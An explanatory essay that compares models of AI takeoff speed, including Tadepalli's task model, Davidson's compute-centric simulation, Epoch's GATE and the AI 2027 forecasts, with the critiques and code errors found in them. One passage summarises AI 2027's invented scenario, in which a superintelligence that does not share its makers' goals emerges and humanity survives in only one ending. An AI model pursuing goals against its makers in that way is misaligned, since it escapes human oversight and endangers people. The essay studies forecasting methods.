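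An old forecast illustrates the risk of extrapolating from a fitted curve. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in the 1960s. The data had supported the curve but contained no information about what families would do once they became richer.

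Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also want evidence on whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which are much easier to observe than the shape of a curve at values nobody has reached.

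### Many tasks instead of one quantity

Ord changes the growth rule but still describes AI by a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also changes that description. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into many tasks, which can replace one another only to a limited degree.

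In this model, progress in AI raises both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Human researchers do the remaining tasks. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

Neither effect is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and total output can't exceed what its existing human and AI workers could supply.

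An explosion therefore requires two conditions, in which *λ* and *β* again stand for duplicated effort and harder ideas:

*λ·η > β* and *λ·μ > (1 − σ)·β*

When technology improves by one percent, efficiency rises by *η* percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by *μ* percent. An explosion in this model requires that share to shrink fast enough, but it doesn't require full automation, since the share never reaches zero.

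Each condition holds exactly when returns to research exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

This figure depends on how much weight each source gets. Tadepalli combines four estimates of yearly efficiency growth: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 on a logarithmic scale. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at small and large scale. The highest comes from the falling cost of running models and gets half the weight because it is closest to what the model requires. If all four counted equally, the returns would be 0.92 and there would be no explosion. With the original weights but without the lowest estimate, the returns would be about 1.26.

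Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. Tadepalli then converts a longer horizon into a share of research by estimating how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the threshold. But the spread comes from METR's test tasks rather than AI research, and only 15 of those tasks took people longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours in the fit would lower the returns to about 1.4.

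Tadepalli then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 200,000 draws. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of them and the capability condition in 85 percent. Both held in 49 percent, producing an explosion. Tadepalli writes that the 49 percent isn't a probability, because the input ranges only cover the published evidence and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

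Adding a second condition thus lowers the share of explosions only from 56 to 49 percent. In this model, as in the simpler ones, the outcome depends mainly on whether efficiency improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is some evidence that the earlier condition didn't arise just from treating research as a single quantity.

However, Tadepalli keeps the power laws and continuous time, so acceleration and infinity always occur together in the model. With a minimum generation time, the same draws could still accelerate, but none would reach infinity. The capability estimate is also open to Ord's objection to time horizons, because it assumes that an AI system that can do longer test tasks can do a larger share of all research. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest obstacles. It also leaves out an explosion driven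 by AI with better research judgement than any human, because it counts such judgement only as higher efficiency on one task.

### A search through a landscape

niplav's program, in which an AI searches a landscape of possible algorithms, has no equation for the pace of research. The AI's capability is the height of its current algorithm multiplied by its resources, which grow about 7.7-fold over a whole run. The region it searches at each step is a box around its current position. The box grows with the square of capability, so an AI that is twice as capable examines roughly four times as many algorithms.

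This produces long waits. Once the AI reaches the highest peak in its box, it stays there, and its capability grows only as fast as its resources. Eventually the box grows large enough to include a higher peak. The AI moves there, which immediately enlarges the box and may bring a still higher peak within range. An observer who measured growth during the wait would find a steady 0.1 percent per step and have no warning of the jump.

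Whether jumps occurred depended closely on the size of the landscape. The five runs without jumps were on the five smallest landscapes, and all nine landscapes with more than a million points had at least one. niplav suggests that jumps come later and are larger on larger landscapes. But the largest landscape, with 43 million points in eight dimensions, had two early jumps of medium size. This may be because it was only nine points wide in each dimension. An AI with a capability of 246 could search four points in every direction, which covered a large part of the landscape at once.

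The count also depends on what qualifies as a discontinuity. In one run, the height of the AI's algorithm rose from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in the first few steps, then stopped. niplav lists this run as having no discontinuity, probably because the early rise was only a climb to the nearest peak.

The steps don't correspond to any particular length of time either. If the growth in resources represents Moore's Law, a step lasts about 0.8 days and a run about four years. If it represents the growth of the world economy, a step lasts 10.5 days and a run 59 years.

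niplav describes the model as highly inadequate for real takeoffs and labels the confidence in the post "highly unlikely". The AI searches the same region again and again instead of remembering what it has seen, and it can't rule out parts of the landscape by reasoning. niplav ran each landscape once, overnight, on a laptop. In niplav's view, the biggest problem is the grid itself, because the space of real algorithms is more like an infinite tree, in which each program branches into two longer ones. A separate problem concerns the heights. Most points on the landscapes are moderately high, whereas niplav expects nearly all real algorithms to have no problem-solving power and a very few to have a great deal. On a landscape like that, an AI might wait much longer between jumps and then make far larger ones, or it might never find a second peak.

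## Do larger simulations escape the limits of toy models?

Each of the models so far leaves out something that another includes. Tadepalli's has no computing power for experiments, for example, and Davidson and Houlden's has no economy to pay for more chips. Davidson had tried to put everything into one program in 2023, two years before his work with Houlden. His report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates research on algorithms, research on chips, spending on AI and the growth of the world economy together. It has about sixteen main inputs and some fifty minor ones, and is the best-documented large simulation of takeoff.

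Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made this a priority. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The 20 percent starting point, which he calls fairly arbitrary, corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

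### Round the loop

At each time step, the program multiplies the quality of algorithms, computing power per dollar and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The product is that run's effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations, and training AI that can do 20 percent of them would take 10^32. These differ by four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. The largest training run he mentions used about 3 × 10^24 operations.

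Once AI can do a task and there are enough chips to run it, people move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the others, so output doubles. Output rises further as AI does more work on its half of the tasks, but the total rise is at most eightfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.67, the value Davidson uses. He applies the same reasoning to research. The extra output pays for larger training runs and the extra research improves chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster in the next step.

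In the program, people also invest more once they notice what AI can do. This "wake up" comes when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks. From then on, research spending grows faster, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

### From eight years to three

Davidson's headline result is that takeoff lasts about three years. He reached it in stages:

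| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, worked out by hand | 8 years |
| Human investment only, in the full program | 12 years |
| With AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

In the hand calculation, companies cross one of the four orders of magnitude quickly by using a larger share of existing chips. They cross the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which takes nearly eight years. The full program adds bottlenecks that lengthen this to twelve years, and automation then shortens it to five.

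The last step, from five years to three, shows an advantage of a large model. Davidson first drew the training requirement and the gap from separate ranges, but some combinations conflict with what AI can do today. If full automation needed only 10^30 operations and the gap were eight orders of magnitude, AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks would have needed only 10^22, and companies would already have built it. The program rejects draws which imply that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. The possibility that research is easier to automate than other work accounts for the remaining year.

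The spread is wide. A tenth of the runs have a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth have one longer than 12.5. (These figures leave out runs in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100.)

### The online version

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website Epoch built for the model. Users can enter their own inputs and see how the main quantities change over time. The site also reports the 10,000 runs, compares several scenarios and describes the mathematics.

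In a second set of runs, the median training requirement for full automation is about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. This moves the median year of full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. So the date is much more sensitive to this input than the length of takeoff is, at least when measured in years.

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The training requirement affected the length of takeoff most, followed by the gap, and then by the penalty for doing research in parallel and the returns to software research. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* found that a larger penalty for parallel research would by itself delay full automation from 2040 to 2045.

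Epoch AI calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". Changing one input at a time from its best-guess value won't reveal the effect of an input that matters only when another has an unusual value.

The two most important inputs are also among the hardest to measure. Davidson took the training requirement from *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates it partly from how much computation brains do. For the gap, he combined several rough comparisons. In one, he noted that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 and guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. In another, he extrapolated "heroically", as he put it, from studies of brain size and IQ and got about two orders of magnitude.

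### A surprise in the code

One online critic found that the model gives a strange result when only the hardest tasks become harder. Suppose someone raises their estimate for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations, but still thinks 20 percent automation needs 10^32. The gap between the two requirements grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and wake-up arrives about two and a half years earlier even though the easy tasks have not changed.

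The critic traced this to a few lines of code. The program has to know how much effective compute each share of tasks requires, but users enter only the requirement for full automation and the gap. The code fills in the rest by dividing the first number by fixed powers of the second. The requirement for 5 percent automation, for instance, is the requirement for full automation divided by the gap to the power 9.5/7. Applying these rules to the two cases gives:

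| Share of tasks | Operations needed, gap of 10^4 | Operations needed, gap of 10^7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| Start of automation | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

Widening the gap leaves the requirement for 20 percent automation fixed and moves the other requirements further from it. The requirement for 6 percent automation, the level that triggers wake-up, falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, so investment takes off sooner.

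The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20 percent no longer depend on the gap above it. In this version, the same change of mind did not affect when wake-up happened, and takeoff lasted 11 years rather than 8.6. Davidson replied that some link between the two ranges is justified, because if tasks are closely bunched above 20 percent, one should expect them to be more bunched below it too. That seems a reasonable guess, but most users of the website wouldn't have known they were making it.

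The code also conflicts with Davidson's own view. As the critic noted, he wrote elsewhere in the report that going from about 1 to 20 percent automation would probably take at least roughly as large an increase in effective compute as going from 20 to 100 percent. With his best-guess inputs, the code starts automation only two orders of magnitude below the 20 percent mark, which is half the gap between 20 percent and full automation.

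### What follows in the model and what follows in the world

The critic's larger objection was to the lessons Davidson drew. One was that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner. In the program, this follows from widening the gap, because AI that can do 20 percent of tasks then arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

But in reality, whatever makes takeoff slow could also change other inputs. Suppose takeoff is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work. The tasks that still need humans might then slow research more, and companies might not be able to afford AI that thinks for a long time about each task. The critic changed the inputs to match this scenario and kept the training requirement the same. Takeoff became slower and full automation came later, the opposite of Davidson's lesson.

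Davidson also concluded that takeoff wouldn't last more than ten years unless full automation was very hard to achieve. The critic imagined a world in which the later tasks need data that hardly exists, investors lose interest, and takeoff takes a long time even though the computation required is not very large. Davidson's program can't produce this world because it has no input for data and no way to represent investors losing interest. Its results therefore aren't evidence against a long takeoff of this kind.

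Users can sometimes represent a missing factor by giving an existing input a new meaning. Davidson suggested this for tasks that don't exist yet. If automation creates new work that AI can't do, users can raise the training requirement to cover it and make the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. The critic replied that the training requirement would then depend on which tasks existed when full automation arrived, and therefore on the date that the model was supposed to predict. A user could check whether the new meaning made sense everywhere the input appeared in a model with two or three equations, but this is much harder in a model with dozens of interacting inputs.

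### The invited reviewer

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited reviewer called the report "something close to the best that can be done with this mode of analysis". The reviewer compared the task to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft or computers.

The reviewer rated the evidence for the gap as a serious problem. Some of the evidence concerned how much computation separates weak from strong performance within one domain, such as the board game Go. The gap in the model is between the valuable tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest, and AI had passed the best human Go players while remaining useless at many other jobs. Several of the comparisons also set only a minimum for the gap, but Davidson averaged them with the rest. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another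 shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four, not the average of three.

A second objection was that some algorithms help more at larger scale, which Davidson's program ignores. Gundlach and colleagues later found this effect. If the trend in the experiments the reviewer cited continued from training runs of 10^24 operations to runs of 10^36, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow about 150-fold. Accounting for this would speed up progress while training runs were growing, whereas a wider gap would slow takeoff.

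The reviewer also noticed that the draft left out a trade-off between training and thinking time. A less thoroughly trained system can often match a better one if it has more time to think. Davidson's summary reports that including this trade-off makes his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

The reviewer also complained that nobody had tested the model. He or she proposed starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, but admitted that Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit those years. A better test might be to identify the model's earliest surprising predictions and see whether they come true.

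The reviewer also had doubts about delays, and pointed out that a lasting minimum delay rules out infinite growth. Ord later made the same point about generation times. Davidson's program omits most delays in putting AI to work. He partly made up for this with the word "readily", which means that a system counts only if organisations could adopt it within a year.

Davidson conceded several of these weaknesses in the published summary and used his judgement to adjust the results for what the program omits. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year, mostly for sudden jumps in capability, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for delays and for work such as gathering data. His median remained three years, but his range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widened to 0.3–20 years.

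Davidson conceded less to a reader who asked whether companies would trust AI with nearly all their research. He replied that he was forecasting what AI *could* readily automate, so a lack of trust wouldn't by itself delay his milestone. AI could therefore pass the milestone while people were still doing much of the research.

### Davidson's inputs three years on

Some of the 2023 inputs now look far too low. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training advanced AI doubled in efficiency every two and a half years. He called this choice conservative, knowing that most measurements gave one to two years. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026, or a doubling about every nine months. Davidson started from a similar figure in his 2025 work with Houlden.

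He also expected the human labour devoted to software research to grow by about 20 percent a year before wake-up and 25 percent after it. Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4-fold a year. Those laboratories are only part of the field, so the comparison exaggerates the error, but the staff most relevant to the largest training runs have grown far faster than even the rate he expected after wake-up.

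Davidson's estimate of the returns to research has held up better. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Epoch's later measurement for image recognition was 1.4, and Tadepalli's central estimate for language models is 1.07. Davidson seems to have underestimated the growth of research effort and efficiency by similar proportions, so their ratio was about right. Checking only the returns would have made the model look well calibrated, even though its software improved at less than half the measured speed.

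Overall, his hand calculation had effective compute growing about fivefold a year at first and later about two and a half times a year. Davidson and Houlden put recent growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, companies would cross four orders of magnitude in four years without any help from AI, compared with eight years in his calculation. But recent growth depends partly on rising spending, which can't continue at the same pace indefinitely.

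The two inputs that matter most, how wide the gap is and how much computation full automation needs, are still guesses because none of these measurements shows either one.

### GATE and the question of who invests

Davidson called his treatment of investment "hacky". In his program, spending grows at one set of rates before wake-up and another afterwards, regardless of profits. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) addresses this by joining a model of AI development to a full economic model. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input.

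GATE has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates how automation affects output, consumption and investment. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides each year's output between consumption and investment in chips, AI research and other capital. The planner tries to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Building too fast raises costs, so the planner can't expand chip production all at once.

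Investment can rise in GATE before AI brings in much money, because the planner foresees what automation will be worth. No such planner exists in reality, but Epoch AI chose one to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", such as how many companies compete to sell AI. Users can make the planner more realistic by switching on uncertainty about how much computation automation requires, or by making the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research.

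GATE also makes other simplifications. Workers whose tasks are taken over by AI either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good. The model omits productivity growth from research unrelated to AI and, like Davidson's model, has no input for data.

Epoch AI offers GATE for exploring a wide range of scenarios and calls the first release "an initial step". If a run shows rapid economic growth in some year, that is what the planner would bring about given the user's inputs, and it is only as likely as those inputs and the planner's behaviour.

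The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE for Epoch AI in *Comments from Ryan*. He thought it was better than earlier models at describing how AI earns money and how that money pays for chip factories. But he objected to its "fatal assumptions", which, as far as he could tell, amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. That would exclude much of what the other models were built to study.

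Greenblatt was also unsure whether he had understood the model. When he ran it online, its 95th-percentile scenario had a much less aggressive takeoff than his own median, and he couldn't tell which inputs caused the difference. He suspected that no setting would reproduce his views. He also didn't know whether some details, such as the computing power used for running AI, affected the results. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but most users would probably give the model less attention than that.

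### The price of detail

Large simulations escape some limits of toy models. They can show whether a result holds when several bottlenecks and feedback loops operate at once, and they can reveal inconsistent beliefs, such as a low training requirement combined with a wide gap. Because Davidson's assumptions were in public code, an outsider could find the one that moved wake-up and replace it.

However, each added mechanism needs inputs that perhaps nobody has measured, and creates more places for errors to go unnoticed. Davidson's documents disagree in small ways. The main text of his summary puts wake-up at 6 percent of tasks, and a footnote puts it at 3. The summary also estimates that unlimited AI labour, without additional physical capital, would raise world output about sixfold, while the full *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold for what appears to be the same quantity. Neither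 discrepancy necessarily changes the main result much, but a reader can't easily tell without running the program.

A toy model that reproduces a large simulation's main result can help keep the simulation understandable. In Davidson's simulation, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, and he found a toy model that gives the same figure. The toy model assumes that the share of tasks left to people falls in proportion to the distance travelled, and that the speed of progress is inversely proportional to this share. When half the tasks are left, progress is twice as fast as with no automation, and when a quarter are left, it is four times as fast. Going from 80 percent of tasks left to none would take 0.8 units of time at the speed without automation, but takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, with the speedup, which is 2.5 times as fast.

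The toy model has no chips, investors or wake-up, so someone who doubts this speed-up can start with the model's two assumptions instead of the program's dozens of inputs. The toy model can't show how many years takeoff would last, because that still depends on how wide the gap is and how fast effective compute grows.

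## What happened when simulation output was read as a forecast?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain. By mid-2027 the company's AI agents do most of its research, and by the end of the year one of their successors is a superintelligence that doesn't share its makers' goals. The story has two endings, and humanity survives in only one. The website also had supporting research, including a simulation of when AI would take over coding and another of how fast AI would progress after that.

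By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched a podcast interview about the scenario. Members of the group spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and a YouTube video about it drew millions of views.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have an AI agent it calls a "superhuman coder". With 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

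Their first method extends the trend in METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. The best public model in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes, and they assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years of human work, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. They gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that the doubling would speed up, about the same chance that it would stay steady, and a 10 percent chance that it would slow down. The simulation then adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. Finally, it moves the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

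The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that each take people about eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's medians include 18 months for handling month-long tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback and 5.5 for anything he hadn't thought of. The seven add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, before counting any speed-up from AI.

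Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part. Each entry below is a median year, followed by a range meant to contain the true date with 80 percent probability.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
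| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and every median in the last row falls in a later year. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters explain that they added about a year to their model's result because governments might intervene, companies might have setbacks, and the laboratories might not make superhuman coders their first priority.

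### From one milestone to the next

The second simulation assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without help from AI or growth in training compute. They then estimate how much AI at each milestone would speed up software research. The program raises the speed-up gradually between these estimates and calculates how much calendar time passes.

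| Milestone | Years of human research to the next one | Speed-up from AI | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

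(They also allow a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so that the first step takes no time.)

The three steps would take humans 118 years of research in total. If the speed-up from AI rises exponentially within each step, they take about 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, a little over ten months in all, and the last step is the shortest even though it needs the most research. If the speed-up instead stayed at 25 times once AI matched the best human researchers, the last two steps would take four and a half years.

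*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* also adds up the human research times, which total well over a century, and argues that the model is not strong evidence for AI in 2027. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't improved limits how much faster the whole job can get. A laboratory can work 250 times as fast only if the activities that AI doesn't speed up took no more than 0.4 percent of its original working time. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is 0.05 percent.

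Kokotajlo and Lifland do allow for bottlenecks. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results. They base the figure of 25 mostly on surveys in which AI researchers answered hypothetical questions. Nobody has seen a laboratory work at even a fraction of the later speeds. The stated 80 percent range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

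### What the year in the title meant

The scenario's authors meant 2027 as the most likely single year. None of them had it as their median when the scenario came out; Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In Lifland's first simulation, the most likely year was 2026, the median was August 2027, and a tenth of the runs ended after 2039.

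On the website, the authors compared their scenario to a war game about Taiwan, which helps officers prepare even though nobody expects the war to follow the script. For that purpose, the simulations only have to show that an arrival in 2027 is possible. But the appendices also gave forecasts, in the form of medians and probability ranges.

### An accelerating curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines simulation, after reading its code and corresponding with its authors. Much of the critique concerns the version of the first method in which the doublings speed up.

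In that version each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. To add up infinitely many of them, let *S* be the total, measured in units of the first doubling:

*S = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 + 0.9·S*

So *S* is 10, and infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first, or 45 months. The horizon after *t* months is

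*H(t) = H₀·(1 − t/45)^(−6.58)*

where *H₀* is the horizon at the start. This is hyperbolic growth, with a growth exponent of about 1.15. After 45 months the formula has no meaning, and when titotal asked it for the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

The simulation stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, so no run contains an infinite value. But the curve must reach that horizon before the date when it would become infinite, which limits how late the superhuman coder can arrive. The table gives the months needed to reach the required horizon, not counting any speedup in research from AI.

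| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve this moves the date by less than eight months. Starting with an AI that can only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds delays it by another eight months. When a Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation, the median moved to 2035 because about half of the runs don't accelerate, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

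The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that doublings get easier because the AI has become more capable, so anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a much longer doubling time. With the numbers above, an AI with a one-millisecond horizon would need three years for its next doubling and 26 years to reach 15 minutes.

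This reading of the curve is consistent, and it avoids the nanosecond values. But the date then depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic chose that figure by judgement and kept it the same in every accelerating run. Reaching ten years would take 37 months at 10 percent, 51 months at 5 percent and 28 months at 15 percent. Lifland had already changed the simulation to let this number vary in May 2025, before titotal's critique came out.

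### Why should the doublings speed up?

The forecasters give two main arguments. The first is that an AI far better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. If researchers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon can't keep growing exponentially until they do. The second is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long project to another.

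A modeller cannot tell from either argument when the acceleration starts. The forecasters acknowledge that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they think this less likely. titotal doubted that long tasks get easier for language models at all, since there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of successive doublings from his own experience as a programmer, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. The estimates suggested that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple.

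The data weren't enough to settle the matter either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points: the accelerating curve and another that also grows faster than exponentially. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each based on a plausible account of which data to trust. Their dates for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique.

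### A bug in the feedback loop

titotal also ran the simulation backwards. In the program, AI made software research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, with Lifland's median, 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder, and the speed-up rose exponentially in between. Extending that curve back to 2022 gives about 0.6, which would mean that AI was then slowing research down by 40 percent. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster between 2022 and 2024.

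The cause was a coding error. Lifland had intended the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the speed-up should have been

*1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87*

but the program calculated √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The simulation therefore gave AI too much credit for speeding up research in the years before full coding automation. Fixing this one error delayed the median by about nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit METR's past data much better, which the forecasters put down largely to luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

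### A graph that didn't come from the model

The scenario's website had a graph of past time horizons with a curve rising towards the superhuman coder. The caption said that each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but the simulation used 10 percent. titotal could not find the curve in the code, and Lifland confirmed that he had drawn it separately to give a rough idea of the scenario. He had meant to replace it with a curve from a real simulation run but ran out of time. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo and Alexander had posted versions of the graph with new AI models added and presented them as weak evidence for the forecast.

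Months later the group found that the curve didn't match its caption. The plotting program had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15 percent easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. The forecasters apologised, but pointed out that the mistake hadn't helped their case. The drawn curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the simulation, so new AI models would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if the forecasters had plotted a typical run. They were right about the direction of the error, but readers who judged the forecast by how well the curve fitted were still judging something other than the forecast.

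The benchmark in the second method had a similar problem. The appendix fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best humans sometime in 2026. The simulation drew the date from ranges the forecasters had set themselves instead of using this result, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The appendix listed these ranges, and the forecasters said the fit had informed the ranges. But they basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and dropped it from their next model.

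### What was left after the corrections

The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After the corrections and improvements these two prompted, and a few the forecasters made on their own, Lifland's median in the time horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The largest single change in the May 2025 revision, a shift of 13 months, came from better accounting for software improvements getting harder to find.

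The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. So 2027 remained plausible, at least for people who accept the remaining assumptions, but the median was wrong by more than two years for reasons unrelated to new events in AI. Lifland had partly expected this. His overall forecast was already 2030 because he suspected the model had faults he didn't know about.

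titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a weak model that looked rigorous. The forecasters replied that people can't avoid such judgements. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that it won't upend the profession before the degree pays off. Since nobody has a well-tested theory, they wrote, "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They also added a disclaimer to both appendices in December 2025, stating that the forecasts rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

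*The practical value of flawed models* sides with the forecasters here and describes titotal as suitably uncertain about AI but far too confident about the philosophy. Another reader disagreed, recalling that a well-known economics paper on government debt had helped justify austerity in Europe until other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet. A flawed model can be worse than none if people trust it more than they would have trusted their own guesses. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thanked titotal for the effort and thought the exchange had worked as it should, since the forecasters had posted a detailed wrong answer and then made it less wrong.

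But far more people had read the story than would ever read the corrections.

### The next model

In December 2025 the group replaced both simulations with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it develops research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The third begins when AI has taken over all the research, and it may or may not be an intelligence explosion.

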